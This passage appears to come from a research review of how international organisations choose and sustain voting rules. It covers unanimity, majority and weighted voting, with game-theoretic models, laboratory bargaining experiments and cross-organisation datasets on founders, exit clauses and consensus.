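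Organisations that handle both sensitive and technical matters may need two rules. Suppose half of the three states' decisions concern technical issues, with the same benefit of 1 but costs of 0.7 or 1.2. An outvoted state saves 0.5 by defying a sensitive decision but only 0.2 by defying a technical one, and either breach ends the same cooperation. If *d* is above about 0.82, the states can use majority rule for everything. Between about 0.73 and 0.82, they do best with unanimity on sensitive issues and majority rule on technical ones. Maggi and Morelli point to the EU, which uses both rules in this way.

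Side payments also make majority rule easier to sustain. If the two supporters in the three-state example each pay the outvoted state 0.05, it saves only 0.4 by refusing, and the discount factor it needs falls from 0.8 to about 0.76. The supporters have to pay after the state has acted, because a state paid in advance is as tempted to refuse as before. But they may then decline to pay, and a state that favours the action may vote against it in the hope of compensation. For these reasons, payments cannot sustain majority rule when the discount factor is very low. Buchanan and Tullock saw compensation as a way to make unanimity workable, whereas here it helps sustain majority rule.

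The final prediction is that organisations may move from unanimity to majority rule but not back. New candidates for membership arrive over time, but existing members can turn them away, so the value of future cooperation never falls. If the benefit of acting together grows enough with the number of members, an organisation that begins with unanimity can later sustain majority rule. Maggi and Morelli mention the EU and the International Organization for Standardization, which gave up unanimity in the 1970s, and say it is hard to think of an organisation that went the other way.

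Two examples and a failure to think of exceptions are not strong evidence. The argument also requires newcomers to be just like existing members, and governments to remain equally patient. If an organisation admitted states with very different interests, or if its governments became less stable, the value of cooperation could fall and majority rule could break down.

With some further assumptions, the model implies that organisations governed by unanimity will tend to be smaller. V1 also predicts this, but because vetoes become more damaging as members are added. A finding that small organisations use unanimity more often would therefore support both explanations without showing which is right.

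Many joint actions do not need every member. When the EU adopted a common currency, for example, the United Kingdom stayed out. Maggi and Morelli extend the model to such cases and find that, at low discount factors, supporters go ahead without the others if there are enough of them. This result assumes that states which stay out receive little of the benefit. If they benefit anyway, even a state that favours the action may prefer to leave it to others.

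Majority rule may also be possible among states that place little value on the future, if the organisation can act for its members. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) models states that can spend resources to support or oppose an action and are not bound by the result of a vote. In the model, arrangements in which members coerce one another work only if the states value the future highly. Delegating the action to an agent uses more resources but works however little they value the future. An organisation's choice of voting rule may therefore depend as much on the powers of its staff as on how much its governments value the future.

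### Members who are not alike

Maggi and Morelli assume that all states are in the same position when they choose the rule. They think this is a reasonable approximation if nobody can predict which issues will come up. For cases where today's differences between states will clearly persist, they suggest that states with less to lose from the end of cooperation are harder to punish, and that the best rule may give a veto only to those states. They offer this as an intuition, without proof.

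For instance, suppose in the three-state example that *d* is 0.9 and one state could get 0.075 per period outside the organisation, while the other two would get nothing. Under majority rule, staying gives the first state only 0.05 more per period, worth 0.45 over the whole future. This is less than the 0.5 it saves by defying a decision, so it would not comply. It would not accept unanimity either, because that yields only 0.0625 per period.

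If this state has a veto, and proposals pass when it and at least one other state are in favour, it is never outvoted and its average gain rises to 0.1875. The other two expect 0.0625 each, worth about 0.56 over the whole future, so they still comply when they lose. V2 ties unequal control to unequal contributions, but in this example the first state contributes no more than the others and gets a veto because it has a better outside option.

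Barberà and Jackson consider another kind of inequality, in which some members are more likely than others to want change. They call a voting rule *self-stable* if no other rule could win enough votes under it to replace it. When all members are equally likely to want change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, apart from a technicality about ties.

The result can be quite different when members are unequal. In one example, six of ten members favour change 99% of the time and the other four only 1% of the time. The six would like four votes to be enough to pass a proposal, and the four would like to require eight. Under a simple majority of six votes, the larger group can lower the threshold to four, but the smaller group then has enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are stable, because neither group can change them alone. In another example, with five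 members of three types, no threshold is stable.

An organisation can avoid this by using a separate rule for changing its voting rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business is always stable if changing it requires unanimity, because there is always at least one member who does not want a higher threshold and at least one who does not want a lower one. A two-thirds requirement for changes is sometimes too weak. They also describe California, where school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters voted to lower it to 55%.

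These results concern which rules survive, not which ones founders choose, and they assume that members obey. They still suggest that a state may accept majority rule on ordinary matters more readily if it can veto changes to that rule. Because they apply only to equal votes, they cannot explain weighted voting.

*Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett 2022) models organisations whose members are unequal and cannot be forced to comply. An earlier version, from 2020, shows that if states can carry out a decision partially, they can always do better than unanimity, however little they value the future (however low their discount factor). An opponent loses less from a partial measure, so it is less tempted to refuse. If decisions are simply yes or no, unanimity is still best when the discount factor is low enough. At intermediate discount factors, inequality can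 help. Some states would comply even if they lost more votes than they do, so the organisation can ask more of them and give more influence to the states most tempted to defect. The best voting weights then change from one decision to the next.

Caro-Burnett applies the model to the UN by dividing states into founders, whose interests the rules serve, and others, whose cooperation the founders need. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is a council on which the founders have permanent seats and vetoes, while the other states take turns. With five founders, a council with ten rotating members and a threshold of nine votes fits the model, and the Security Council has these same numbers.

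The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model allows a range of council sizes and thresholds. Six rotating members and a threshold of seven, for example, would satisfy the same condition. The vetoes are also unsurprising, because the model counts only the founders' interests. The model also requires rotating members to be chosen for their views on the decision at hand, whereas real members serve for two years and vote on many subjects. Caro-Burnett suggests that governments may reveal their views informally before the elections, and describes the model as a good approximation for a single issue. The model does show that states without a vote can have good reason to obey a council, as long as membership is worth more to them than defiance.

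### Buying votes

In most of these models, a vote shows which side a state is on but not how strongly it feels. Posner and Weyl regard this as a basic flaw of majority rule in *Voting Squared* (2015). If a proposal would give two states a gain of 1 each and a third state a loss of 5, majority rule passes it despite the net loss of 3. A veto would let the third state block the proposal, but it would also let a state block one it only slightly disliked.

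*Quadratic voting* is meant to avoid both problems. Members buy votes, and Posner and Weyl set the total price at the square of the number bought, so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a member stops buying when the next vote is no longer worth its price. A state with five times as much at stake would therefore buy about five times as many votes, and the third state in the example would win. In principle, this protects a minority with strong interests without giving anyone a veto.

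Quadratic voting would not remove the problem of compliance. One state could still lose heavily if many others each gained a little, and nobody could force it to accept the result or pay for its votes. Posner and Sykes, who propose quadratic voting for international organisations, concede that it may be too new or unusual for states to adopt soon.

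## Bargaining experiments on unanimity and majority

In Maggi and Morelli's model, states vote on a proposal that somebody has already written. Real states usually have to negotiate the text first, which lets a state with a veto hold out for better terms, as Buchanan and Tullock warned.

### Holding out for a better deal

Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that nearly every attempt at international cooperation starts with a distribution problem and then runs into an enforcement problem. In his model, two states have to choose between two agreements, as in the Battle of the Sexes, and cooperation cannot start until one state gives in. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*.

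Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, each state would gain 6 a year from the agreement it prefers and 5 a year from the other. A year of holding out costs a state the 5 it could have had by giving in. If its rival gives in first, it wins an extra 1 a year from then on, which is worth 10 today if states discount future gains at 10% a year. Neither state knows when the other will give in. The model has several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies that no state would gain by abandoning alone. In the one with the longest delays, two states in the same position take on average

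(*H* − *L*)/(2*rL*)

years to agree, where *H* is the yearly gain from the preferred agreement, *L* the yearly gain from the other, and *r* the discount rate. In the example this is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that time. If *r* falls to 5%, the prize doubles to 20 while a year's waiting still costs 5, so the average delay doubles to two years.

States that value the future more are therefore more willing to comply when outvoted, as in Maggi and Morelli's model, but they also bargain harder before reaching an agreement. Fearon expects states to bargain more stubbornly over lasting agreements, such as border settlements, than over short-lived ones, such as a joint intervention in currency markets.

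Some history fits this account. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In 1955, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the United States should not give up bargaining power in arms talks for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. But these are illustrations, and Fearon acknowledges that governments' discount rates are very hard to measure.

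The result also depends on there being only two possible agreements. If states can agree on a compromise between the two, and each knows the least the other would accept, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know this, agreement may again be delayed, because a state can hold out to show that it is not bluffing.

### Committing to a minimum

Fearon's model has only two states, which can only agree unanimously, so it cannot compare voting rules. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) compares them for larger groups. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 observation that negotiators can gain by limiting their own ability to make concessions. A government might announce its demands publicly, so that retreating would be embarrassing, or send a delegate with no authority to accept less. The paper's recent example is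 a public statement the Turkish president made before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO. Observers read it as an attempt to extract concessions from other members.

In each round of the model, every member can commit to rejecting any share below a minimum it chooses. Each commitment may then fail, for example because new facts give a government an excuse to change its position. A randomly chosen member, no longer bound by its own commitment, proposes how to divide the gains, and the others vote.

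Suppose that three members are dividing 100 under unanimity, that a gain loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, and that commitments hold half the time. In one equilibrium, each member commits to refuse any share below about 42. If both of the proposer's partners remain committed, satisfying them would leave the proposer with 16, less than the 29 it can expect from waiting, so there is no deal. This happens in a quarter of all rounds. If only one partner remains committed, that partner gets 42 and the other two members get 29 each. A member could prevent the deadlock only by lowering its demand to 29, which is no more than it expects from waiting.

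Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an equilibrium with wasteful delay exists under unanimity for any number of members. An equilibrium without delay may also exist, but only if commitments are reliable enough. They must hold at least 50% of the time with three members, about 92% with ten and about 97% with 27. When commitments often fail, each member is tempted to raise its demand in the hope of taking what another member's failed commitment has freed. The required reliability rises with membership because more members make it more likely that at least one commitment will fail.

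Under any threshold below unanimity, even one that requires all members but one to agree, the delay disappears. A proposer can leave out whoever demands too much, so members undercut one another until nobody commits to demanding more than they would expect to get by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg therefore suggest an all-but-one rule for the EU, where a 2020 survey of diplomatic sources found that only six governments supported wider use of qualified majority voting. Under that rule, a state with one ally could still block most decisions it opposed.

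The sharp difference between unanimity and all-but-one probably would not hold outside the model. The model leaves out the possibility that two states could coordinate their demands and block a decision together. It also assumes that the others can go ahead without the excluded member, that the group can divide the gains in any way it likes, and that an early agreement is always good. Its explanation of why vetoes encourage tough demands is more convincing than its prediction that removing a single veto would end delay.

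### Delay in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the voting rule while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible with real organisations. Most use a game devised by the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and another round begins. In the game's standard solution, the first proposal passes under any voting rule.

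In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) had 48 Oxford students play this game in groups of three. Each student played fifteen games, with new partners each time, and was paid their winnings from one game. Their *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014) repeated the comparison with 101 students in groups of three and seven. The table shows how many first-round proposals received enough votes to pass.

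| Experiment | Group size | Sum to divide | Loss after a failed round | Passed under majority | Passed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | £20 | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| 2014 | 3 | £20 | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| 2014 | 7 | £50 | 50% | 75% | 67% |

Unanimity caused more failures in all three comparisons. The statistical evidence is weaker than it would be if the proposals were independent, because students in the same session could influence one another. In the 2014 experiment, which had eight sessions, the effect of unanimity was significant only at the 10% level after allowing for this influence.

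Buchanan and Tullock's argument suggests that people with a veto will also bargain harder, and in the 2013 experiment they did. When members were offered about 30% of the money, roughly the minimum worth accepting in theory, 64% refused under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. But refusing gained them little in the 22 cases where a veto was decisive. The rejected offers averaged 28% of £20, or £5.60. In the next round the same people were offered an average of 32%, but the sum had shrunk to £18, so this came to £5.76.

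The 2014 experiment did not confirm that individuals act tougher under unanimity. In groups of seven, people offered less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. More proposals failed under unanimity mainly because more people had to accept them. If six voters each accepted 91% of the time, the average in these groups, and decided independently, all six would accept 57% of the time. The actual figure was 67%, so the refusals must have been concentrated on certain proposals.

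The disadvantage of unanimity did not grow with group size, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock had expected. It was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. Larger groups had more failures under both rules, partly because proposers asked for more relative to an equal share.

Fearon's reasoning implies that people should hold out less when delay costs more. But in groups of three, making a failed round five times as expensive barely changed the pass rate, though this comparison is between two separate experiments. An earlier study by Fréchette and colleagues did find more failures when the sum did not shrink.

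The rules also produced very different divisions. In the last ten games of the 2013 experiment, more than three-quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost everyone was offered at least 30%. Majority rule was faster partly because the group could ignore a member, and a state that wants a veto is afraid of being ignored in this way.

### When waiting is worthwhile

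In these games, every delay is a loss. But sometimes a group gains by waiting, and majority rule may then lead it to agree too early. Suppose that three people can divide 12 now or 15 in the next round, when each expects to receive 5. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote and can offer 5 for it and keep 7, so they make a deal now and the group loses 3. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to offer 5 to each of the others and keep only 2, so they prefer to wait.

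*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) tested this idea in a laboratory with a sum of money that could grow or shrink unpredictably. As theory predicts, unanimity was more efficient when waiting could be worthwhile, and groups tended to settle early under majority rule. But people under majority rule shared the money more equally than the theory predicts. The experiment gives some support to V3 because it suggests that vetoes can be useful when the gains from a decision are uncertain. But it tested uncertainty about how much there would be to divide, not fear of a harmful decision.

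Unanimity can also work well when a group makes many decisions. In *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, Macé and Treibich (2023) give an example with three members. Some proposals bring them payoffs of 5, 1 and −3, and others bring 5, −1 and −1, with each member equally likely to get any of the three payoffs. Every proposal has a positive total, so all three members would gain in the long run by passing everything. If each votes only for proposals that benefit it immediately, majority rule passes only the first kind and unanimity passes nothing.

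That poor alternative gives members with vetoes a strong reason to cooperate. If 80% of proposals are of the first kind and any breach ends cooperation, members will pass everything under unanimity when the discount factor is at least 0.75. Under majority rule, it must be about 0.83, because a member who breaks the arrangement still benefits from the proposals that pass anyway. Macé and Treibich also describe an experiment by Charroin and Vanberg (2021) in which three voters could trade votes across issues. Trading made groups better off under unanimity but not always under majority rule. An agency that makes decisions often may therefore suffer less from vetoes than the one-off bargaining games suggest.

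### Objecting without blocking

Members may also disagree because they have different information, even if they all want the same result. Under unanimity, a member with doubts must either support a proposal or block it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared unanimity with a rule that lets members vote for a proposal, vote against it or veto it. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. Each member can still block the proposal, but a vote against it does not automatically do so.

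The participants, students in Bonn, played fifty rounds in groups of nine. In each round a computer secretly selected a red jar or a blue jar, and each student saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, with red as the default outcome. Everyone earned 100 points if the group decided correctly and 10 if it didn't, so nobody could gain by holding out.

When a ball matched its jar 70% of the time, groups made the wrong decision in 38.3% of the later rounds under unanimity and in 12.7% under majority rule with a veto. Even a group that used all its information perfectly would have been wrong 9.9% of the time. Under unanimity, students who saw a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, although one red ball was weak evidence. Under majority rule with a veto, they could vote against blue without vetoing it, and they nearly always did.

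In another version, a single red ball outweighed eight blue ones. The error rate was 10.0% under unanimity, 13.3% with the third option and 29.3% under simple majority. The first two rates do not differ significantly. A veto is therefore useful when one member may have decisive evidence of danger, and the third option keeps the veto from doing much damage when the evidence is weak.

Unlike diplomats, the students could not talk to one another. Bouton and colleagues cite a study by Goeree and Yariv (2011) in which discussion before the vote greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. Discussion may help less when people are dividing money. Miller and Vanberg cite two experiments in which discussion increased the proposer's advantage.

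### From students to states

A student who gets nothing under majority rule cannot undo the deal, because the experimenter pays out the money as the majority decided. The student goes home with a £4 participation fee. A state that is outvoted could refuse to carry out the decision or leave the organisation, so a quick majority agreement might never take effect. The experiments therefore overstate the advantage of majority rule for decisions that need every member's cooperation.

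These experiments may understate the delay that vetoes cause. The students in Miller and Vanberg's games answered to nobody, whereas a government may have promised voters or parliament that it would not accept less than a certain share. The games gave players no way to make such commitments, which cause delay in Miettinen and Vanberg's model. Fearon notes that domestic politics can also make each new offer slow to prepare.

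The players were also equals, apart from the random choice of proposer. An exception is a 2010 experiment by Kagel and colleagues, described by Miller and Vanberg, in which only one member of a group of three had a veto. That member received a larger share, and the group took longer to agree. One would expect the same of a state with a special veto, but the veto was the player's only advantage, whereas a powerful state might also have a good outside option or provide most of the money.

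As in the experiments, vetoes should make a worthwhile proposal more likely to fail at first when states are dividing gains. Majorities of states will probably also neglect members whose votes they don't need. The percentages should not be applied to states, because they come from students dividing up to £50 in groups of at most seven. A third voting option is most likely to help expert panels, whose members mostly want the same answer, and least likely to help governments that would use their vetoes to bargain.

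## What the data on hundreds of organisations show

Experiments can isolate the effect of a voting rule, but learning which rules governments choose requires data on real organisations. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. Half of the organisations created in this period had fewer than ten founding members, so large ones such as the UN and the WTO are exceptions.

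Many organisations have several decision-making bodies and use different rules for different subjects. Blake and Payton looked at each organisation's highest body, which nearly always includes every member, and recorded its rule for ordinary substantive decisions. They classified these rules as unanimity, majority rule or weighted voting, and counted qualified majorities as majority rule if members had equal votes.

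About 45% of the organisations chose majority rule, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that rounds Blake and Payton's figures. All three rules stayed in use throughout the period, but new organisations adopted weighted voting noticeably less often after the late 1970s, a decline Blake and Payton do not explain. States have still accepted weighted voting since 2005, for example in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and in ITER, a nuclear fusion project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU.

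### Four aims that compete

Blake and Payton argue that founders want a voting rule to serve four aims, though no rule achieves all four. Founders want *control* over what the organisation decides and *effective membership*, meaning that the states the organisation needs will join. They also want *compliance* from members that dislike a decision, and *responsiveness*, so that the organisation can act quickly when circumstances change.

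| Rule | Control | Effective membership | Compliance | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member can block | Joining is safe for everyone | High | Low |
| Majority | No member can block alone | States that expect to lose votes may stay out | Uncertain | High |
| Weighted | Concentrated in a few members | Attractive to the most important states | Low among members with few votes | Depends on whether the largest members agree |

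Unanimity does well on compliance because, as Maggi and Morelli explained, no state has to carry out a decision it voted against. This advantage could fade if a state's interests change and another member vetoes its attempt to revise an old decision. Blake and Payton expect this to be uncommon, because the dissatisfied state can threaten to veto new proposals in return and many policies expire or come up for renewal.

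The International Bauxite Association illustrates the problem of membership. Australia, the only developed country among its founders, wanted unanimity, and the others agreed so that Australia would join.

Under weighted voting, small members have little reason to obey decisions they could not influence, but the largest members can often get them to comply with rewards or threats. A leading commodity producer, for example, can change its output to move prices against a state that breaks its quota. Responsiveness varies more, depending on whether the members with the most voting power agree. Blake and Payton treat the Security Council's vetoes as a form of weighted voting, and disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union often paralysed the Council during the Cold War. In the IMF, the rich countries that held most of the votes broadly agreed on its goals, so it could expand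 its work.

Blake and Payton inferred what founders cared about from the kind of organisation they were creating, and did not measure compliance or responsiveness. Their data can therefore show, for instance, that banks tend to have weighted votes, but not that members of organisations with weighted voting comply less.

### Which founders chose which rule

Blake and Payton estimated how an organisation's subject and founding members affect the probability of each voting rule. Their reference case is an organisation with about 15 founders, none of them a major power, that deals with neither economics nor security. It has roughly a 25% chance of adopting unanimity and less than a 10% chance of weighted voting, so majority rule is by far the most likely choice. The table shows how the probabilities change from this baseline.

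| Feature at founding | Predicted effect | Bearing on the conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting up 76 percentage points | Supports V2 |
| Commodity organisation | Weighted voting up 30 points | Supports V2 |
| At least one major power | Weighted voting up 8 points | Supports V2, weakly |
| About 5 founders instead of 15 | Unanimity at about 50% instead of 25% | Supports V1 |
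| More than 40 founders | Unanimity close to zero, majority rule above 90% | Supports V1 |
| Security organisation | Unanimity up 48 points | Does not test V3 |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity up 36 points | Does not test V3 |
| More democratic founders | No significant effect | Tests none of the three |

The results for banks and commodity organisations are good evidence for V2, which links unequal control to unequal contributions. A bank needs states that can put in capital, and a commodity organisation needs the main producers or consumers. Members' contributions are also easy to count, so negotiators have an obvious basis for dividing votes.

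Having a major power among the founders has only a small effect on the voting rule. An organisation that is neither a bank nor a commodity body will probably give its members equal votes even if a major power helped found it. Powerful states seem to get extra votes mainly when the organisation depends on something they supply. Alternatively, major powers may accept equal votes in organisations whose decisions matter little to them, and Blake and Payton's data cannot rule this out.

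V2 also leaves open how to measure a contribution. *The global democratic deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) calculates that low-income countries pay 26 times as much per IMF vote as high-income countries, relative to the size of their economies. High-income countries hold 70% of the votes. The IMF fits V2 if contributions are measured in money, but not if they are measured relative to the size of each country's economy.

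The pattern for V1 is clear, but its cause is uncertain. Founders who want vetoes may keep their organisations small, and Maggi and Morelli's model predicts the same pattern.

Hooghe and Marks (2014) provide a second test in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, using data on 72 organisations in 2010. They measure *pooling*, the extent to which states give up their individual vetoes and accept collective decisions. Their scale covers the voting rule, whether members must ratify decisions afterwards, and whether decisions are binding. Pooling was greater in organisations with more members, as V1 predicts.

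One of their cases shows this happening within a single organisation. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, needed two-thirds of its members to ratify a convention before it became binding. As the membership grew, this became harder, so since 1972 the organisation has routinely presumed that a state consents unless it objects within a set time. Hooghe and Marks also note a counterexample from one of the original case studies for the rational design project, in which the airlines' association used unanimity more in its annual conferences on fares as its membership grew.

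### Stakes, scope and uncertainty

Blake and Payton argue that governments insist on a veto over security and economic policy because these affect a state's survival and a leader's chances of staying in office. This is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's argument about severe harm than to V3, which says that states want more power to block when they are uncertain about the state of the world. On this explanation, the security result does not support V3, because a government can know exactly what it would lose from a decision and still want to block it.

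The dataset has no measure of how uncertain the founders were. Its three classes are also too broad to test part of what V3 predicts. A two-thirds threshold gives groups of states more power to block than a simple majority does, but Blake and Payton count both as majority rule. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict V3.

Hooghe and Marks come closer to testing it. They found less pooling in organisations that cover a wider range of subjects. The Andean Community, for example, began as a common market and later took on social and environmental policy. It has a strong secretariat that drafts legislation and can take members to court, but members have kept their vetoes over final decisions. Hooghe and Marks reason that governments cannot predict which future decisions will cause trouble at home, and that a wider remit makes such trouble more likely.

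This is the kind of uncertainty V3 describes, and it is also the deeper kind that Wendt criticised the theory for leaving out. But the range of subjects an organisation covers is only a rough measure of uncertainty. A broad organisation also touches more important interests, so governments might keep their vetoes because of the stakes alone. An organisation with a single task can also face great uncertainty if nobody understands the technology it regulates, which a count of subjects would miss.

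### The spread of consensus

Blake and Payton have no separate class for consensus. They count the WTO, for example, as a majority organisation, although its members hardly ever vote.

An earlier paper, *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton, 2010), identified 18 organisations whose founding rules combine consensus with a formal vote. Nine use weighted votes and the other nine use equal votes. Payton argues that whichever group expects to lose a vote will press for consensus. In the IMF this would be the developing countries, and in bodies with equal votes it would often be the major powers.

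Major powers helped to found 78% of these organisations, compared with 59% of those that vote without a consensus stage. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The list also leaves out consensus that develops through practice. The UN Charter does not mention consensus, but the General Assembly adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote.

*What Consensus?*, a conference paper by Gould (2016), treats consensus as its own category in data on 219 organisations. Consensus was the main procedure in 27% of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Blake and Payton had found that unanimity became more common over time relative to majority rule. Gould thinks they were observing the rise of consensus instead, because strict unanimity was the rarest rule in Gould's data and had stopped spreading.

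Gould found strict unanimity in 15% of organisations with fewer than thirty members and in none with more than 61. Majority rule was more than twice as common in organisations with over 90 members as in smaller ones. Only 90 organisations appear in both Gould's dataset and Blake and Payton's, so these results are partly independent support for Blake and Payton's finding on size. But consensus was more common in organisations with more founders, which contradicts V1 if consensus gives every member a veto.

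How much opposition it takes to block a consensus depends on the organisation. In the International Renewable Energy Agency, members can reach consensus even if two of them object. In the IMF, the chair may find a consensus once the directors who support a position have enough votes to pass it. In others, such as the WTO, one objection is enough to stop a decision. Gould argues that in all of them, nobody records how each government voted.

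Gould believes that consensus spread because this secrecy lets elected governments accept bargains abroad that would be unpopular at home. With other factors at their averages, the estimated probability of consensus is 39% when the founders are, on average, slightly more autocratic than democratic, and 62% when nearly all are full democracies. Democracies might also simply value broad agreement, which would produce the same pattern. The presence of the United States made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the most powerful state drove the change.

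### Exit clauses in place of vetoes

One would expect states without a veto to ask for more protection of other kinds, where it is available. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans tested this for exit clauses, which give members a legal right to withdraw. They extended Blake and Payton's data to 2014 and obtained a sample of 264 organisations.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
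|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Exit clauses are more common where small states can be outvoted. Daßler and colleagues estimate that the probability of an exit clause is about 40% under unanimity and almost 70% under majority and weighted voting taken together, after controlling for the organisation's subject, the number of members and differences in their power.

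They explain this with a model of a weak state and a stronger group. Suppose the weak state gains 4 from the organisation's initial policies and would lose 2 by leaving without a legal right to do so. Once it has joined, the stronger group can adopt new policies that shift gains to itself. If the weak state has neither a veto nor an exit clause, the group can take 6, because the weak state is then left with −2, which is no worse than leaving. A weak state that foresees this will not join. The group can take only 4 if the weak state can leave freely, and nothing if it has a veto.

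The stronger group therefore prefers to offer an exit clause, while the weak state prefers a veto. In this example, an exit clause leaves the weak state with nothing, but Daßler and colleagues expect that in practice a group would not push the weak state that far, because of norms or because it does not know exactly how much the weak state will tolerate.

Founders settle the voting rule and the exit clause together, so Daßler and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. They argue that the pattern counts against uncertainty as the main reason for exit clauses, since a state that feared being singled out by an unexpected event would want an exit clause under any voting rule. This inference is too quick, because uncertain states may want some form of protection and accept either a veto or an exit, in which case the same pattern would be consistent with V3.

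In 63 of the organisations, nearly a quarter, members had neither an individual veto nor an exit clause. The World Health Organization is one example. The model allows for this when a state could gain so much by breaking away that the others have to keep it satisfied anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain all 63 cases. Some states may have accepted the risk because the organisation had little power over them. Members of 39 organisations, including OPEC, had both a veto and an exit clause.

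### Democracies and autocracies

Most studies have found little sign that democracies accept majority voting more readily than autocracies, although many scholars expect them to. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) report that Daugirdas and Ginsburg examined about 400 founding treaties and found about as much majority voting in authoritarian organisations as in democratic ones.

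Tallberg and Vikberg think these studies mixed two types of organisation. A *general-purpose* organisation, such as the EU, can take up new subjects as they arise, while a *task-specific* one has a fixed job. They followed 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019 and compared each with itself as its membership became more or less democratic. In general-purpose organisations, more democratic memberships tended to go with more majority voting. They found no such relationship in task-specific ones. Results were similar in a larger sample of 74 organisations.

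Their explanation is that autocratic leaders fear open-ended cooperation because it might spread to subjects that affect their ability to reward supporters or repress opponents. A fixed task is less risky for them. If this explanation is right, a narrow mandate should make it easier for democracies and autocracies to agree on a voting rule. The three conjectures about control treat all states alike, so they could not have predicted this difference.

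The voting rule also affects what an organisation with both democratic and autocratic members can do later. *Democratic memberships in international organizations* found that majority rule made it easier for democracies to open organisations to outside groups, because autocracies had less power to block the change. This is direct evidence that voting rules affect decisions, though only on one subject. Forethought also describes a survey in which people who work at international organisations rated the organisations as worse at solving problems when they used consensus. But the respondents may have blamed the rule for disagreements that would exist under any rule.

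### Missing organisations and mixed rules

These datasets contain only organisations that exist or once existed, so they show how common each rule is among successful negotiations, not how likely states are to accept it. Suppose that governments propose 100 organisations with weighted voting and 20 with unanimity, and create 20 of each. A researcher would find the two rules equally common, although states had accepted every proposal for unanimity and only a fifth of those for weighted voting.

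At least one important failure involved a dispute over voting rules. Governments planned an International Trade Organization after the Second World War but never created it. According to Payton, one reason was that they could not reconcile equal votes with the weighted system that Britain wanted.

Blake and Payton could not find the voting rules of 68 (20%) of the 334 organisations they set out to cover. Unanimity's share is 35% among the organisations whose rules they found, but across all 334 it could be anywhere from about 28%, if none of the 68 used it, to about 48%, if all did. The missing organisations did not differ significantly from the others in size or age, but they were less likely to deal with economics or to have major powers among their founders. Gould counts more organisations in the list Blake and Payton started from and puts their coverage at only 61%.

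The regressions also treat each organisation's voting rule as an independent choice. If the founders of later development banks copied the World Bank, the 25 banks and funds among the economic organisations provide much less evidence for V2 than 25 separate negotiations would. Daßler and colleagues doubt that copying explains exit clauses, because the details of the clauses vary so much, but nobody has made a similar check for voting rules.

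Blake and Payton recorded only the voting rule each organisation had at its founding, arguing that organisations rarely replace one system with another and usually just adjust the weights or thresholds. The founding rule is the right one to study for predicting what founders will accept, but it is less useful for predicting how an organisation will work decades later. The General Assembly, for example, often avoids votes.

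Coding each organisation under a single voting rule is a more serious limitation. Under the WTO's treaty, two-thirds of the members must agree to admit a new one, and three-quarters must agree to waive an obligation. ITER has weighted votes but requires unanimity for its budget and for new members. In the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, a simple majority is enough for most questions, but the budget needs two-thirds. Forethought's comparison of individual organisations suggests that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and changes to the treaty. Blake and Payton deliberately left out special rules like these, so we can learn little from their results about the decisions where states are most likely to demand a veto.

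## How particular voting rules were negotiated and used

Negotiation histories can show who asked for a voting rule and what the others got in return, which statistics on founding treaties cannot. The rational design project relied on such histories from the start, and its contributors judged each conjecture that their case studies could test.

Across all the conjectures, nearly 70% of the results were clearly favourable and about 11% clearly unfavourable. Only four results concerned control. The conjecture that each state has less control in a larger organisation (V1) received one negative score. The conjecture that links unequal control to unequal contributions (V2) received one qualified positive score, and the conjecture that uncertainty increases the power to block (V3) received two positive scores. All four came from two of the eight studies, one on European payments and one on air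 fares. Koremenos and colleagues call the findings on control "sparse" and say that the limited support surprised them.

They also warn that their results have gaps, because contributors concentrated on the conjectures most directly relevant to their cases. A study that did not discuss V3 might still be one in which states faced great uncertainty and did without vetoes. Two other organisations, one for communications satellites and one for seabed mining, add cases in which states argued openly about votes.

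### A majority board beneath a national veto

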